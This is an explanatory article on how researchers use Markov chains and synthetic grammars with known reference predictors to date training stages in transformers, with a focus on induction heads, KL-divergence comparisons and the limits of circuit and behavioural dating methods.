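# Synthetic grammars and Markov chains as tests of when transformers learn

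## Transformers, induction heads, grammars and training stages

Synthetic grammars and Markov chains are artificial random processes that generate sequences of symbols. Researchers train transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models, on these sequences to find out what a network learns and when in training it learns it. This question is hard to pose precisely for ordinary text because nobody has a complete list of what there is to learn from it. Researchers know the rules of an artificial process, so they can calculate how well a network would predict if it had learned all of them or only some. The process that generates a network's training sequences is its *source*. A *stage* is a stretch of training in which the network behaves like one particular simple predictor, and a *stage boundary* is the step at which one stage ends and the next begins.

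### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training consists of many small steps. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of sequences, compares its predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it) to make those tokens slightly more probable.

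The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For one prediction, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 on the right token gives a loss of 0, a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69 nats, and a uniform guess among 65 characters gives 4.17 nats. Researchers average the loss over many positions and plot it against training steps to get the loss curve. They also save copies of the weights during training, called *checkpoints*, which let them examine the half-trained network afterwards.

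### Markov chains, n-grams and grammars

In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one. For example, a chain might have two symbols, A and B. After A, the next symbol is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After B, each has probability 0.5. In the long run, A makes up five sixths of the sequence.

No predictor can bring the loss on this chain down to zero, since the chain is random. After a B the best possible prediction is fifty-fifty, at a cost of 0.69 nats. Now take a cruder predictor that ignores the present symbol and always gives A five sixths and B one sixth. After a B its average loss is 0.99 nats. The surplus of about 0.29 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution p and the predicted distribution q:

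D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

KL divergence is zero only where the two distributions agree. Over the whole sequence, the crude predictor has an average loss of 0.45 nats per token and the perfect one 0.39. A *reference predictor* is one that, like the crude predictor, uses only part of the source's structure and has a loss that anyone can calculate. KL divergence also measures how close a network's output is to that of any reference predictor.

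An *n-gram* is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram predictor uses the previous n−1 tokens to predict the next one. From "the cat sat on the mat", a bigram predictor (n = 2) would learn that "cat" and "mat" are equally likely after "the", while a trigram predictor would assign all the probability to "mat" after "on the". A unigram predictor uses only how often each token occurs. For a Markov chain, a bigram predictor is sufficient. The counts behind an n-gram predictor can come from all the training data, in which case the network must store them in its weights, or from the current sequence, in which case it must compute them afresh each time. Computing counts from the current sequence is a form of *in-context learning*, and much of the literature on training stages is about how this ability develops.

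A context-free grammar has more structure than either. It is a set of rewriting rules, each of which replaces one symbol by a string of symbols regardless of what stands around it. A small one for English:

- S → NP VP
- NP → the N
- VP → V NP
- N → dog, or cat
- V → chased, or saw

Starting from S and applying rules until only words remain, one can get "the dog chased the cat". The parse tree records which rule produced which part:

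```
S
├── NP
│   ├── the
│   └── N ── dog
└── VP
    ├── V ── chased
    └── NP
        ├── the
        └── N ── cat
```

S, NP, VP, N and V are *latent symbols*, which appear in the tree but never in the sentence. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) adds a probability to each rule. If dog and cat are equally likely, and so are chased and saw, each of the eight possible sentences has probability 1/8. Even in this small grammar, a trigram predictor can't tell whether "the dog" is the subject, so that a verb follows, or the object, so that the sentence ends.

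A sentence can also have more than one parse tree. In "I saw him with the binoculars", an example from *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026), either person may be holding the binoculars. Small artificial grammars can be ambiguous too. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) gives a grammar with three symbols per level in which the string "efdef" has two parse trees that put it in different classes. The best prediction of a missing token has to weigh all the trees that fit. The inside–outside algorithm does this without listing them. It adds up probabilities over longer and longer spans of the sentence, then carries the totals back down to the missing token.

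### The induction head

A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then reads the vectors at all positions it has access to and adds its own output to the vector at each position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token (a *logit*) and the scores into probabilities.

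Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. At position i, with residual stream xᵢ, a head computes a *query* W_Q xᵢ. At each position j up to and including i, it computes a *key* W_K xⱼ and a *value* W_V xⱼ, which contains the information to be moved. A softmax turns the dot products of the query with the keys into positive attention weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one and determine how much the head takes from each position. The head then adds W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ to the residual stream at position i.

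The prediction rules a transformer can represent depend on how many attention layers it has. Elhage and colleagues show that with none, it can represent only bigram statistics. One layer adds "skip-trigrams", rules of the form "if A came somewhere earlier and the present token is B, make C more likely". These rules are still entries in a table of what the training data contained. Two layers allow an *induction head*, which doesn't depend on such a table. In the sequence A B C D A, for example, the network has to predict what follows the second A.

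1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* at the position of B attends one place back, to the first A, and copies A's identity into B's residual stream. The stream at B now holds "this is B" and also "A came just before".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final A forms a query from that token's own identity, A.
3. The key at B's position comes from the copied information, so it also encodes A. Query and key match, and the head puts most of its attention on B.
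4. The head copies B's identity to the final position and raises the logit of B.

In a sequence A B … A, an induction head's keys are shifted by one token, so a search for A finds the token that came after it. This takes two layers because an earlier head must first give B and the second A some information in common. They start with none, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*.

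The circuit works whatever tokens A and B are, even on random tokens in orders that the training data never contained. Its standard definition relies on this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Researchers can use prefix-matching scores to test every head at every checkpoint.

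If a token A has occurred several times with different successors, a head can attend to all of those successors at once, and their weighted average approximates the transition probabilities out of A. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) calls this circuit, which is required to predict an unfamiliar Markov chain, a *statistical induction head*.

There is decent evidence that the circuit causes the improvement in loss, at least in very small networks. Muşat and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer transformer to look up a label in a list of item–label pairs. They proved that, from zero initial weights and under some symmetry assumptions on the data, training can move the weights in only 19 directions, however large the network is. Three of these mattered in practice: one makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the matching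 label, and one outputs that label. The loss fell as these three grew. When the researchers held the other sixteen at zero, it fell in much the same way, if anything slightly sooner.

### A bump in the loss

Interest in when transformers learn began with larger networks and real text. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a sequence minus the loss at the 500th. This gap was under 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump, the only place in training where it was not convex. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump and very little in-context learning.

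The fact that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time is weak evidence that one causes the other, especially since nearly all the models processed the same tokens in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models too, and it came earlier in deeper ones. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run this test on the full-scale models and described their evidence there as correlational. Whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models is still in dispute. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and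 Schneider, 2025) cites work by Yin and Steinhardt that attributes learning from a few examples in the prompt to a different set of heads.

The date itself turns out to move with the training set-up. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the number of tokens N at which the heads emerge to the batch size B (sequences per step) and the context size C (tokens per sequence), and got

N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38, with T = e^13.26

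Model size made no significant difference. By this formula, a run with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step forms its induction heads at about 46 million tokens, and one with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at about 820 million. The public OLMo models come with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and by the first the model has already trained on 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late to see the induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues found only one public model family, Pythia, with early enough checkpoints.

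### Why text has no answer key

Induction heads are about the easiest case for studying when a transformer trained on text learns a skill. Researchers had already reverse-engineered the circuit, they had a score for measuring it, and its formation changed the average loss visibly. Few other skills meet even one of these conditions. Olsson and colleagues remark that learning arithmetic, for example, would have a microscopic effect on the loss curve.

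Sudden changes can also occur while the loss curve stays smooth. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that many abrupt changes at different times add up to a gradual decline, so averaging all data into one number conceals most of them. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that a variant of BERT, a model that fills in masked words, went through clear transitions in phrase-level performance while its validation loss fell smoothly. Researchers commonly respond by picking a skill in advance and tracking it, but this can't show when the model learns skills they didn't think to track.

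One can also divide up the training run first with a *detector*, a procedure that finds stage boundaries without using information about the source. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* for a two-layer model of about 3 million parameters trained on text. They used the local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights. They found five stages, then looked for changes in the model during each one. In most stages they found one, with the model learning bigrams first, then common n-grams, and then forming previous-token heads, followed by induction heads.

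That is a reasonable result, but it is hard to know what would have counted as failure. A boundary with no matching change might be a false alarm, or it might mark a skill that nobody measured. A skill that the detector missed altogether would probably go unnoticed. More measurements would cover more skills, but they would also produce more accidental matches, because with enough of them something will change near almost any boundary. The exercise lacks an independent list of what the model had to learn and when it learned each item. Kangaslahti and colleagues had part of such a list when they tested their own method on three-digit addition, where carrying a digit is a known skill, so they could check whether the method recovered it. No such list exists for English, and for syntax in particular, Parley notes that tracing the responsible circuits in real models often takes manual work and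 human judgement.

### Three kinds of source

Researchers who want to know when a transformer learns something have mostly used three kinds of artificial source. The simplest is the Markov chain. Edelman and colleagues draw a new transition matrix at random for every training sequence, so a network gains nothing by memorising any one chain. It has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, and its progress can be measured by how good that estimate is at each point in training.

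Bigram-memory tasks require both memory and context. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which most tokens follow one chain shared by all sequences, which the network can store in its weights. A few *trigger* tokens are each followed by the same *output* token throughout a sequence, but the pairings are redrawn for each new sequence, so "q" might always precede "z" in one and "m" in another. Memorising bigrams helps the network predict the shared chain, while an induction head helps it predict the outputs after triggers, so researchers can measure when each develops within a single training run.

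In a grammar, the structure is hierarchical. Neighbouring tokens carry a little information about the next one, and the latent symbols further up the tree carry more, but the network isn't shown those symbols and has to infer them from the sentence. In the layered grammars that Parley uses, each further level of the tree that a network takes into account lowers the best loss it can reach by a calculable amount.

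## How a known data source gives training stages a date

Parley applies to layered grammars a method that works for any source with known rules. Researchers define a series of reference predictors, from one that uses no information about the source to one that uses all of it, and calculate the loss of each. They then train a transformer and compare it with every predictor at each checkpoint. If the transformer's loss levels off at the value calculated for one of the predictors, and its outputs match that predictor's, the transformer is in the corresponding stage.

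### A two-state chain

For example, a Markov chain with states 0 and 1 might stay in state 0 with probability 0.9 and in state 1 with probability 0.6. It then leaves state 0 with probability 0.1 and state 1 with probability 0.4. In the long run it must move from 0 to 1 as often as from 1 to 0, so if π₀ and π₁ are the shares of time it spends in each state, 0.1 π₀ = 0.4 π₁. Because the shares add up to 1, π₀ = 0.8 and π₁ = 0.2.

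A predictor that guesses uniformly gives each state a probability of 1/2 and has a loss of

ln 2 = 0.693 nats

A predictor that uses only token frequencies always gives state 0 a probability of 0.8 and state 1 a probability of 0.2. Its loss is

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.1785 + 0.3219 = 0.500 nats

A predictor that knows the transitions has a different loss in each state:

- after a 0: −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325
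- after a 1: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673
- on average: 0.8 × 0.325 + 0.2 × 0.673 = 0.395 nats

| Reference predictor | Probability of 1 after a 0 | Probability of 1 after a 1 | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Token frequencies | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.500 |
| True transitions | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.395 |

The chain's entropy rate is 0.395, and no predictor can have a lower loss. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) constructs explicit weights that let a one-layer transformer reach the entropy rate of any two-state chain. The loss of a network trained on this chain should therefore start near 0.693 and may end near 0.395. If the network uses only token frequencies for a while, its loss should level off near 0.500 on the way.

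The gap between 0.500 and 0.395 is 0.106 nats. About 0.076 of that comes from the positions after a 1, which make up only a fifth of the sequence, because the token frequencies are furthest from the true probabilities there. A network that had learned only what follows a 1 would already have closed over 70% of the gap. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) splits the KL divergence between a known automaton and a trained model in this way, by state or by symbol, to measure how well the model has learned a chosen part of the source.

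### Behavioural dates

A plateau at the right height is good evidence of a stage, but different predictors can have the same loss. Suppose a network has learned the transitions out of state 0 exactly, but after a 1 it gives another 1 a probability of only 0.15. Its loss on this chain is also about 0.50 nats, although it isn't using token frequencies. The KL divergence between its outputs and those of the token-frequency predictor is 0.037 nats, which shows that the two differ.

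Edelman and colleagues therefore use both kinds of evidence. They draw the losses of the reference predictors as horizontal lines across the loss curve, and they separately plot the KL divergence between the network's output and each predictor's output over training. The lowest KL curve at a given step identifies the stage. The *behavioural date* of a stage boundary is the step at which the network's predictions become closer to the new reference predictor than to the old one, which is where their two KL curves cross.

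Even in the two-state example, the date of the change depends on the measure. Suppose the network's probabilities move in a straight line from the token frequencies to the true transitions. The loss completes half of its fall from 0.500 to 0.395 when the probabilities have moved just over a quarter of the way. The KL curves cross almost exactly at the midpoint, where the network is about 0.025 nats from each predictor (measured as D(reference‖network)) and the loss has completed three quarters of its fall. Accuracy, the share of positions at which the network's top guess is right, stays at 0.80 until the probabilities have moved three quarters of the way. It then jumps to 0.84 because, after a 1, the network starts to give another 1 more than an even chance.

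Some studies also use reference levels for accuracy. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) trains three networks on a chain with four equally common states, which stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next. Always guessing the same state would be right 25% of the time, and the best possible predictor is right 75% of the time. These levels are easy to read but less suitable for dating training stages, because accuracy misses any change in the predicted probabilities that doesn't change the top guess.

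### One chain or a fresh chain each time

A network trained on a single fixed chain can store the transition probabilities in its weights. Makkuva and colleagues observed this in a one-layer transformer trained on a chain with leaving probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. The contribution of attention was about 1% of the size of the attention layer's output, so the network was predicting from the current token alone. A stage boundary in such a run shows when the network memorised a small table of probabilities, which doesn't help date when a network learns to use context.

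A run can also get stuck at one of the intermediate predictors. Many language models use the same weights to embed tokens and to score them at the output, which is called *weight tying*. For one-layer transformers with tied weights, Makkuva and colleagues proved that the loss landscape has a bad local minimum where the model predicts only the token frequencies, whenever the two leaving probabilities add up to more than 1. With leaving probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, their tied network settled at this minimum, with a loss of 0.666 nats compared with the chain's entropy rate of 0.619. The untied network learned the correct transitions. A plateau at 0.666 could therefore be a temporary stage or the end of learning, and the loss curve up to that point doesn't show which.

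When every training sequence comes from a new chain, as in Edelman and colleagues' set-up, the network has to read its context, and the best predictor weighs the evidence so far. For a chain with k states, and with all transition probabilities equally likely beforehand, they give its estimate for a move from i to j as

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where cᵢⱼ is the number of moves from i to j so far and Nᵢ is the number of moves out of i. In the sequence 0 0 0 1 0 0, the chain has made four moves out of state 0 and stayed there in three of them, so the estimate for staying is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 2/3. That holds even if the true probability is 0.9. The loss of this reference predictor is therefore higher early in a sequence and approaches the entropy rate as the context gets longer, and researchers have to average it over positions and over many chains. The best predictor from token counts alone is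 more awkward. It has to estimate the long-run shares of the states in a random chain, and these have no simple distribution, so Edelman and colleagues work with an approximation.

In an intermediate case, the training sequences come from a finite set of chains, so the network can memorise the set and use the context only to identify which chain produced the sequence. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares networks in this case with four reference predictors. Two of them choose among the memorised chains, one by how often each state occurs in the sequence and the other by how often each pair of neighbouring states occurs. The other two use the same statistics but allow for any chain that the general distribution could produce. Which predictor a network resembles depends on the number of chains in the set. Above one threshold, the network at some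 point behaves like the general predictor based on pair frequencies, and above a second, higher threshold it continues to do so indefinitely. Between the two thresholds, it learns this general method but later stops using it.

### Measuring the circuit

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) measures the KL divergence between trained networks' predictions and the true transition probabilities on five-symbol Markov chains, where the next symbol depends on the previous two. Because matching outputs don't show how a network makes its predictions, the paper also examines the attention weights. Heads in the first layer copy tokens from particular distances back, and the second layer compares these copies with the present context.

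To date a circuit's formation, researchers need a number that they can compute at every checkpoint. Aoyama and colleagues compute four such numbers from one test. They feed the network a random sequence of tokens x, normally 50 long, twice in a row. The first copy always contains the correct next token for the second, and because the sequence is random, statistics learned in training don't help predict it.

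The *prefix-matching score* of a head is the average attention it pays, from each position in the second copy, to the token that came next in the first copy:

PS = (1/|x|) Σ α(i, i − |x| + 1), summed over i from |x| + 1 to 2|x|

Here α(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. If |x| is 50, then the token at position 73 is the same as the token at position 23, and an induction head at position 73 should attend to position 24. A head that always puts all its attention on the correct position has a score of 1.

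*Logit attribution* measures what the head does with the token it attends to. Aoyama and colleagues multiply the head's output by the matrices that map it to logits, which gives the head's contribution to each token's logit. They centre these contributions, keep the positive ones, and compare the correct token's contribution with those of the other tokens in the sequence. This captures only the head's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers.

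*Associative recall* is a behavioural measure that tests the network as a whole. Recall accuracy is the share of positions in the second copy at which the network's top prediction is the correct token. The *mean rank* is the average place of the correct token in the network's ranking of the vocabulary, where 1 is best and, for the GPT-2 tokeniser, 50,257 is worst. Prefix matching and logit attribution instead measure individual heads, so they give a *circuit date*, the step at which a measurement inside the network shows that the circuit has formed.

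The prefix-matching score needs careful interpretation because an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Edelman and colleagues point out that the second layer's attention pattern can look completely different from its final form just because the first layer isn't ready, even when the second layer's own weights are already close to their final values. A rise in the score therefore marks the step at which the two heads begin to work together, though one of them may have formed some time earlier.

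Attention scores are of little use for the latent symbols of a grammar, which aren't located at any one token. Here researchers use a *linear probe*, a small classifier that they train separately to read a chosen quantity from the network's internal vectors. Parley takes the residual-stream vector h at one position, after one layer and at one checkpoint, and fits

q(z) = softmax(W h + b)

to predict the latent symbol z. Only the probe's own W and b change during this fitting. The labels are available because the grammar generated the sentences, and Parley trains each probe on about 33,000 of them and tests it on others. If the probe can identify the symbol, the vector contains it in a form that a linear map can extract.

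In an *ablation*, researchers remove a component, for instance by replacing a head's output with zeros or with its average, and measure how much worse the network predicts. A known source makes the result easier to interpret because researchers can compare it with a calculated loss. If removing one head raises the network's loss from the transition-counting level back to the token-counting level, they can reasonably conclude that the network needs that head to use transitions.

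### From a curve to a date

Aoyama and colleagues plotted their four measures for a 125-million-parameter model trained on text. All four changed abruptly at about the same time, but the rise in recall accuracy came slightly after the other three changes. Accuracy lagged for the same reason as in the two-state example. The correct token can climb from 50,257th place to second without affecting accuracy, while the mean rank improves throughout.

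To compare such curves across runs, they date each one by a single step. They fit three connected straight lines to the curve, for the initial flat stretch, the rise and the final plateau, and use the first *knot*, where the flat line meets the rising one. Two rules from earlier work instead use the steepest point of the curve or the first point above a fixed threshold. Suppose a score stays at 0 until step 1,000 and then climbs in a straight line to 0.8 at step 3,000. The first knot is at step 1,000, and a threshold of 0.4 gives step 2,000. The steepest-point rule doesn't give a single step, because the slope is constant during the rise. The knot rule dates the start of a change and depends less on how high the curve goes. This helps when comparing induction heads across runs, because their final scores are lower when the batch size is larger.

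Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads emerge rests on dates that they read from the prefix-matching scores of 35 models. They fitted one of the same form for each of the other measures. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, the formulas work out as follows:

| Measure | What it describes | Fitted date (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | Where the best head attends | 2,900 |
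| Logit attribution | Which token the best head promotes | 3,200 |
| Recall, mean rank | How highly the network ranks the correct token | 3,400 |
| Recall, accuracy | Whether the correct token is the top guess | 9,200 |

These values come from fitted curves rather than any single run. Even so, the step count for what is supposedly one event is about three times higher when it is dated by recall accuracy than by the prefix-matching score. A claim that a circuit formed "before" or "after" a change in behaviour therefore means little unless it is reported with the two measures and the dating rule.

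### What blurs a date

Researchers can only examine a network at the steps where they saved it. Aoyama and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 million tokens between 10 and 100 million, and every 100 million after that. In the configuration above, each step uses 16,384 tokens, so the checkpoints are about 610 steps apart when the induction heads form. The fitted dates for prefix matching, logit attribution and mean rank lie within 500 steps of each other, so one run with these checkpoints couldn't reliably put them in order, though it could separate any of them from recall accuracy. Parley's probes are much further apart, at steps 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152. Parley chose these steps to represent the stages, and the probes show which latent symbols are readable in each stage, but not whether a symbol became readable shortly before or after the loss fell.

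The choice of time axis also affects how long a delay looks. Steps 2,900 and 9,200 can look close together on a logarithmic axis, where they are half a power of ten apart, but on a linear axis the delay is more than twice as long as all the training before it. Changing the axis can also change the date itself, because a rise that is straight on one axis is curved on the other, so the three-line fit puts its knot in a different place. Which of two runs forms induction heads earlier can also depend on the unit of time. Aoyama and colleagues find that larger batches make induction heads appear earlier when training is counted in steps, but later when it is counted in tokens.

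The same threshold can mean different things in different set-ups. With a context of four tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly already puts 0.25 on the correct token. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a score had to reach 0.72 to stand out from chance (at the 1% level) with a context of 4 tokens, but only 0.35 with 8 and 0.16 with 16. Using one cut-off for all three would misidentify some heads as induction heads or miss real ones. A measure can also have a threshold built into it. With a batch size of 512, the network seemed to have failed to learn the task when judged by recall accuracy, although its mean rank had improved abruptly.

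Repeating a run with a different random seed moves the date a little. Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations with three seeds each. Judging by their size, the dates they report appear to be base-10 logarithms of the step. If so, the standard deviations are between about 2% and 15% of the step count. For the configuration in the table, the standard deviation is 7%, or about 200 steps, which is close to the fitted gap between prefix matching and logit attribution. Comparing two measures within each run is safer than comparing their averages across runs. Averaging the curves themselves is worse, because it makes their rises look more gradual.

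A more basic problem with probes is that they can find information the network doesn't use. For example, a probe can usually read the current token's identity from its embedding at step 0, before any training, because even random embeddings differ from token to token. Parley's results are not that trivial, since the deeper latent symbols become readable only at later checkpoints, as the loss falls. But a symbol could become readable as a by-product of something else the network is learning, and the probe's accuracy would look the same. Ablation is a better test of use, but removing one head may change very little if another can do the same job.

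A circuit score can also miss a circuit, because it measures only one particular mechanism. In some of Aoyama and colleagues' runs on highly repetitive synthetic data, the prefix-matching score stayed low while logit attribution and recall were high. They could not explain this, but suggest that these heads may do induction in some other way. Such a run has no circuit date if the date is based on prefix matching, even though the network has learned to copy from its context.

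## In-context Markov chains: from token counts to induction heads

Edelman and colleagues generate each training sequence from a new Markov chain with k states. They draw each row of the chain's transition matrix from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal 1, which makes every set of k probabilities that add up to 1 equally likely. With two states, the probability of staying in a given state is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first token comes from the chain's long-run distribution, and the sequence normally has 100 tokens. Most experiments use two or three states and a small transformer with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and 16-dimensional vectors.

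### Two ways to predict an unfamiliar chain

Suppose a chain has the states A, B and C, and the context so far is

A B A B C A B A

A has occurred four times, B three times and C once, so a network with a *unigram* strategy would expect another A. A network with a *bigram* strategy would expect B, because the chain has made three moves out of A, all to B. The best estimate, (cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k), gives B a probability of (3 + 1) / (3 + 3) = 2/3, and A and C (0 + 1) / (3 + 3) = 1/6 each.

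| Strategy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Unigram (raw frequencies) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Bigram (best estimate) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The added 1s come from the Dirichlet distribution. They stop the predictor from ruling out a move to C after only three observations. The best unigram strategy would correct its frequencies in a similar way, but the correction matters less as the context gets longer.

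How much each strategy lowers the loss depends on the distribution of chains. Over random two-state chains, uniform guessing has an average loss of 0.69 nats. A predictor given each chain's long-run state frequencies would average 0.56, and one given the transition probabilities would average 0.48. A network has to estimate these from the context, so its loss is slightly higher. If it learns the strategies one after the other, its loss should fall by about 0.13 nats and then by about 0.08.

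### Three stages

The loss does fall in two quick drops, separated by a long plateau during which it improves only slightly. The plateau lies at the loss that Edelman and colleagues calculated for the unigram strategy, and the second drop brings the loss close to the best possible level. The KL divergences point to the same stages. During the plateau, the network's predictions are much closer to the unigram strategy's than to the bigram strategy's. Around the second drop, they move toward the bigram strategy's and away from the unigram strategy's. Ten runs with different random seeds all followed this course, though they made the transitions at different training steps.

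Attention is uniform at the start of training. By the end, the first layer has a previous-token head and the second layer has a statistical induction head. The unigram strategy needs only uniform attention. A head that attends equally to all positions and copies their tokens outputs an average that contains the frequency of each token, so the network only has to learn to turn this average into suitable logits.

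One-layer networks reach the unigram level but stay there, even with eight times as much training. Edelman and colleagues tried them with and without feed-forward layers and with two kinds of positional encoding, and none did notably better. This fits the idea that the second drop comes from an induction head, which needs two layers.

When the researchers used more states, the loss still had a plateau before the final drop. With 100 tokens of context, they couldn't recognise this plateau as a unigram stage because the unigram and bigram predictions were too similar. With 200 tokens, the predictions differed enough for the stage to be visible. The bigram strategy needs longer contexts when there are more states because it has more probabilities to estimate.

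The pattern extends to chains in which the next token depends on the previous two. For these, the researchers used three attention heads per layer and 200 tokens of context. The network went through four stages, in which its predictions resembled uniform guessing, then unigrams, then bigrams, then trigrams. Networks with one head per layer did not get past the bigram stage.

### A change before the second drop

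Some of the preparation for the second drop happens while the loss is still nearly flat. In the first layer, attention depends mostly on how far back a token is, so one can measure the layer's weight on each distance. Edelman and colleagues found that shortly before the second drop, the layer had started to favour odd distances in general, such as one, three and five tokens back, over even ones, although the final circuit needs attention only to the previous token. In a two-state run, this pattern was visible after 64,000 training sequences, or 1,000 steps.

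Longer odd distances are no use to the finished circuit, but they can be useful to a half-trained one. Take two chains with two states each. One is "sticky" and stays in its current state with probability 0.9, whichever state that is. The other is "alternating" and stays with probability 0.1. The probability of finding each chain in its original state after one, two or three steps is:

| Chain | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
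|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Alternating | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

To predict the next token, the network has to infer which kind of chain produced the sequence. The best evidence is the tokens one step after earlier occurrences of the current token. The tokens two steps after them don't help, because their probabilities are the same for both chains. The tokens three steps after them point to the right answer, but more weakly. Over many random chains, training therefore pushes the first layer somewhat toward attending three tokens back, and little or not at all toward attending two tokens back.

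The odd–even pattern shows that the positional weights change during the plateau, even though the predictions still look like the unigram strategy's. A circuit date based on these weights could therefore come before the behavioural date. The paper doesn't define when the pattern begins, so it is unclear how much earlier the circuit date would be.

### Removing the unigram signal

To test whether the unigram strategy helps or hinders learning the bigram strategy, Edelman and colleagues varied how informative token counts are. They used two states and first drew the probability x that state 1 follows state 1. They then drew the probability that state 1 follows state 2 from within 0.2 of a centre that they could set anywhere between x and 1 − x.

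If the centre is x, the next token has nearly the same distribution after either state, so successive tokens are almost independent and token counts are close to the best predictor. If the centre is 1 − x, the two rows of the transition matrix are roughly mirror images, so the chain spends about half its time in each state and token counts are hardly better than guessing. The researchers trained networks on distributions across this range and tested them all on the original task. The networks trained on mirrored chains learned much faster and had no long plateau.

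This is evidence that the unigram strategy slows learning, but the experiment also more than doubled what the networks could gain from learning the transitions. In exactly mirrored chains, a predictor that uses the transition probabilities has a loss about 0.19 nats lower than one that uses only the long-run shares, compared with about 0.08 nats in the original task. The networks on mirrored chains would therefore probably have learned the transitions sooner even if no simpler strategy had interfered. A cleaner experiment would keep this loss difference constant and change only how useful token counts are.

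In the abstract of the original paper, Edelman and colleagues claim evidence that the unigram solution "may delay" the bigram one. They dropped the "may" for a workshop version. The experiment seems to me too weak to support the stronger claim without the cleaner comparison.

### Why the first layer waits for the second

To explain the order of events, Edelman and colleagues analysed a much simpler model with only two sets of weights. A vector v stands in for the first layer, where v₁ is the weight on the current position, v₂ the weight on the position before it, and so on. A k × k matrix W stands in for the second layer and determines how strongly each token matches each other token. At position p, the model's score for token i is

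f(p, i) = Σₜ Σₛ v₍ₜ₋ₛ₊₁₎ W(xₚ, xₛ)

where t runs over the positions up to p at which token i occurs, and s runs over the positions up to t. Each occurrence of i therefore adds to the score of i, and it adds more if the tokens at or before it match the current token.

This model can represent both strategies. If v₂ is 1, the rest of v is 0 and W matches each token only with itself, the score is the number of times i has followed the current token. If v₁ is 1, the rest of v is 0 and every entry of W is 1, the score is the number of times i has occurred.

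Training starts with all the entries of v equal and all the entries of W equal. The researchers worked out what the first two steps of gradient descent do to a model with two states:

1. In the first step, the diagonal entries of W, which match a token with itself, grow about four times as much as the others. The second layer has begun to look for the right thing. The update to vⱼ is roughly proportional to (t − j + 1)(t − j + 2), where t is now the length of the sequence. For 100 tokens, v₂ grows 98% as much as v₁, and v₃ 96% as much. Nothing singles out the previous token.
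2. In the second step, W already favours equal tokens, so the gradient for v depends on what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. This makes v₂ the largest entry, and the first layer starts to look one token back.

The first layer thus gets a useful signal only after the second has started to match tokens. If W changes slowly, the model spends some time with a nearly uniform W and a v that leans towards v₁, which is close to the unigram strategy. In exactly mirrored chains, the first update no longer leans strongly towards v₁, which is consistent with the faster learning in the unigram-removal experiment. The same calculation also produces the odd–even pattern, which the researchers then looked for in real transformers.

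The proof covers two states, very long sequences and a model without softmax. It also replaces the cross-entropy loss with a margin loss, which penalises a wrong token when its score comes too close to the right token's. The margin is set so large that the loss stays linear. When the researchers trained the simplified model with cross-entropy, it spent much less time near the unigram strategy than the transformer did, if any. The proof therefore explains the order of learning better than the long plateau. The order is also less certain in the transformer, where the researchers say the evidence that the second layer learns first is not so clear.

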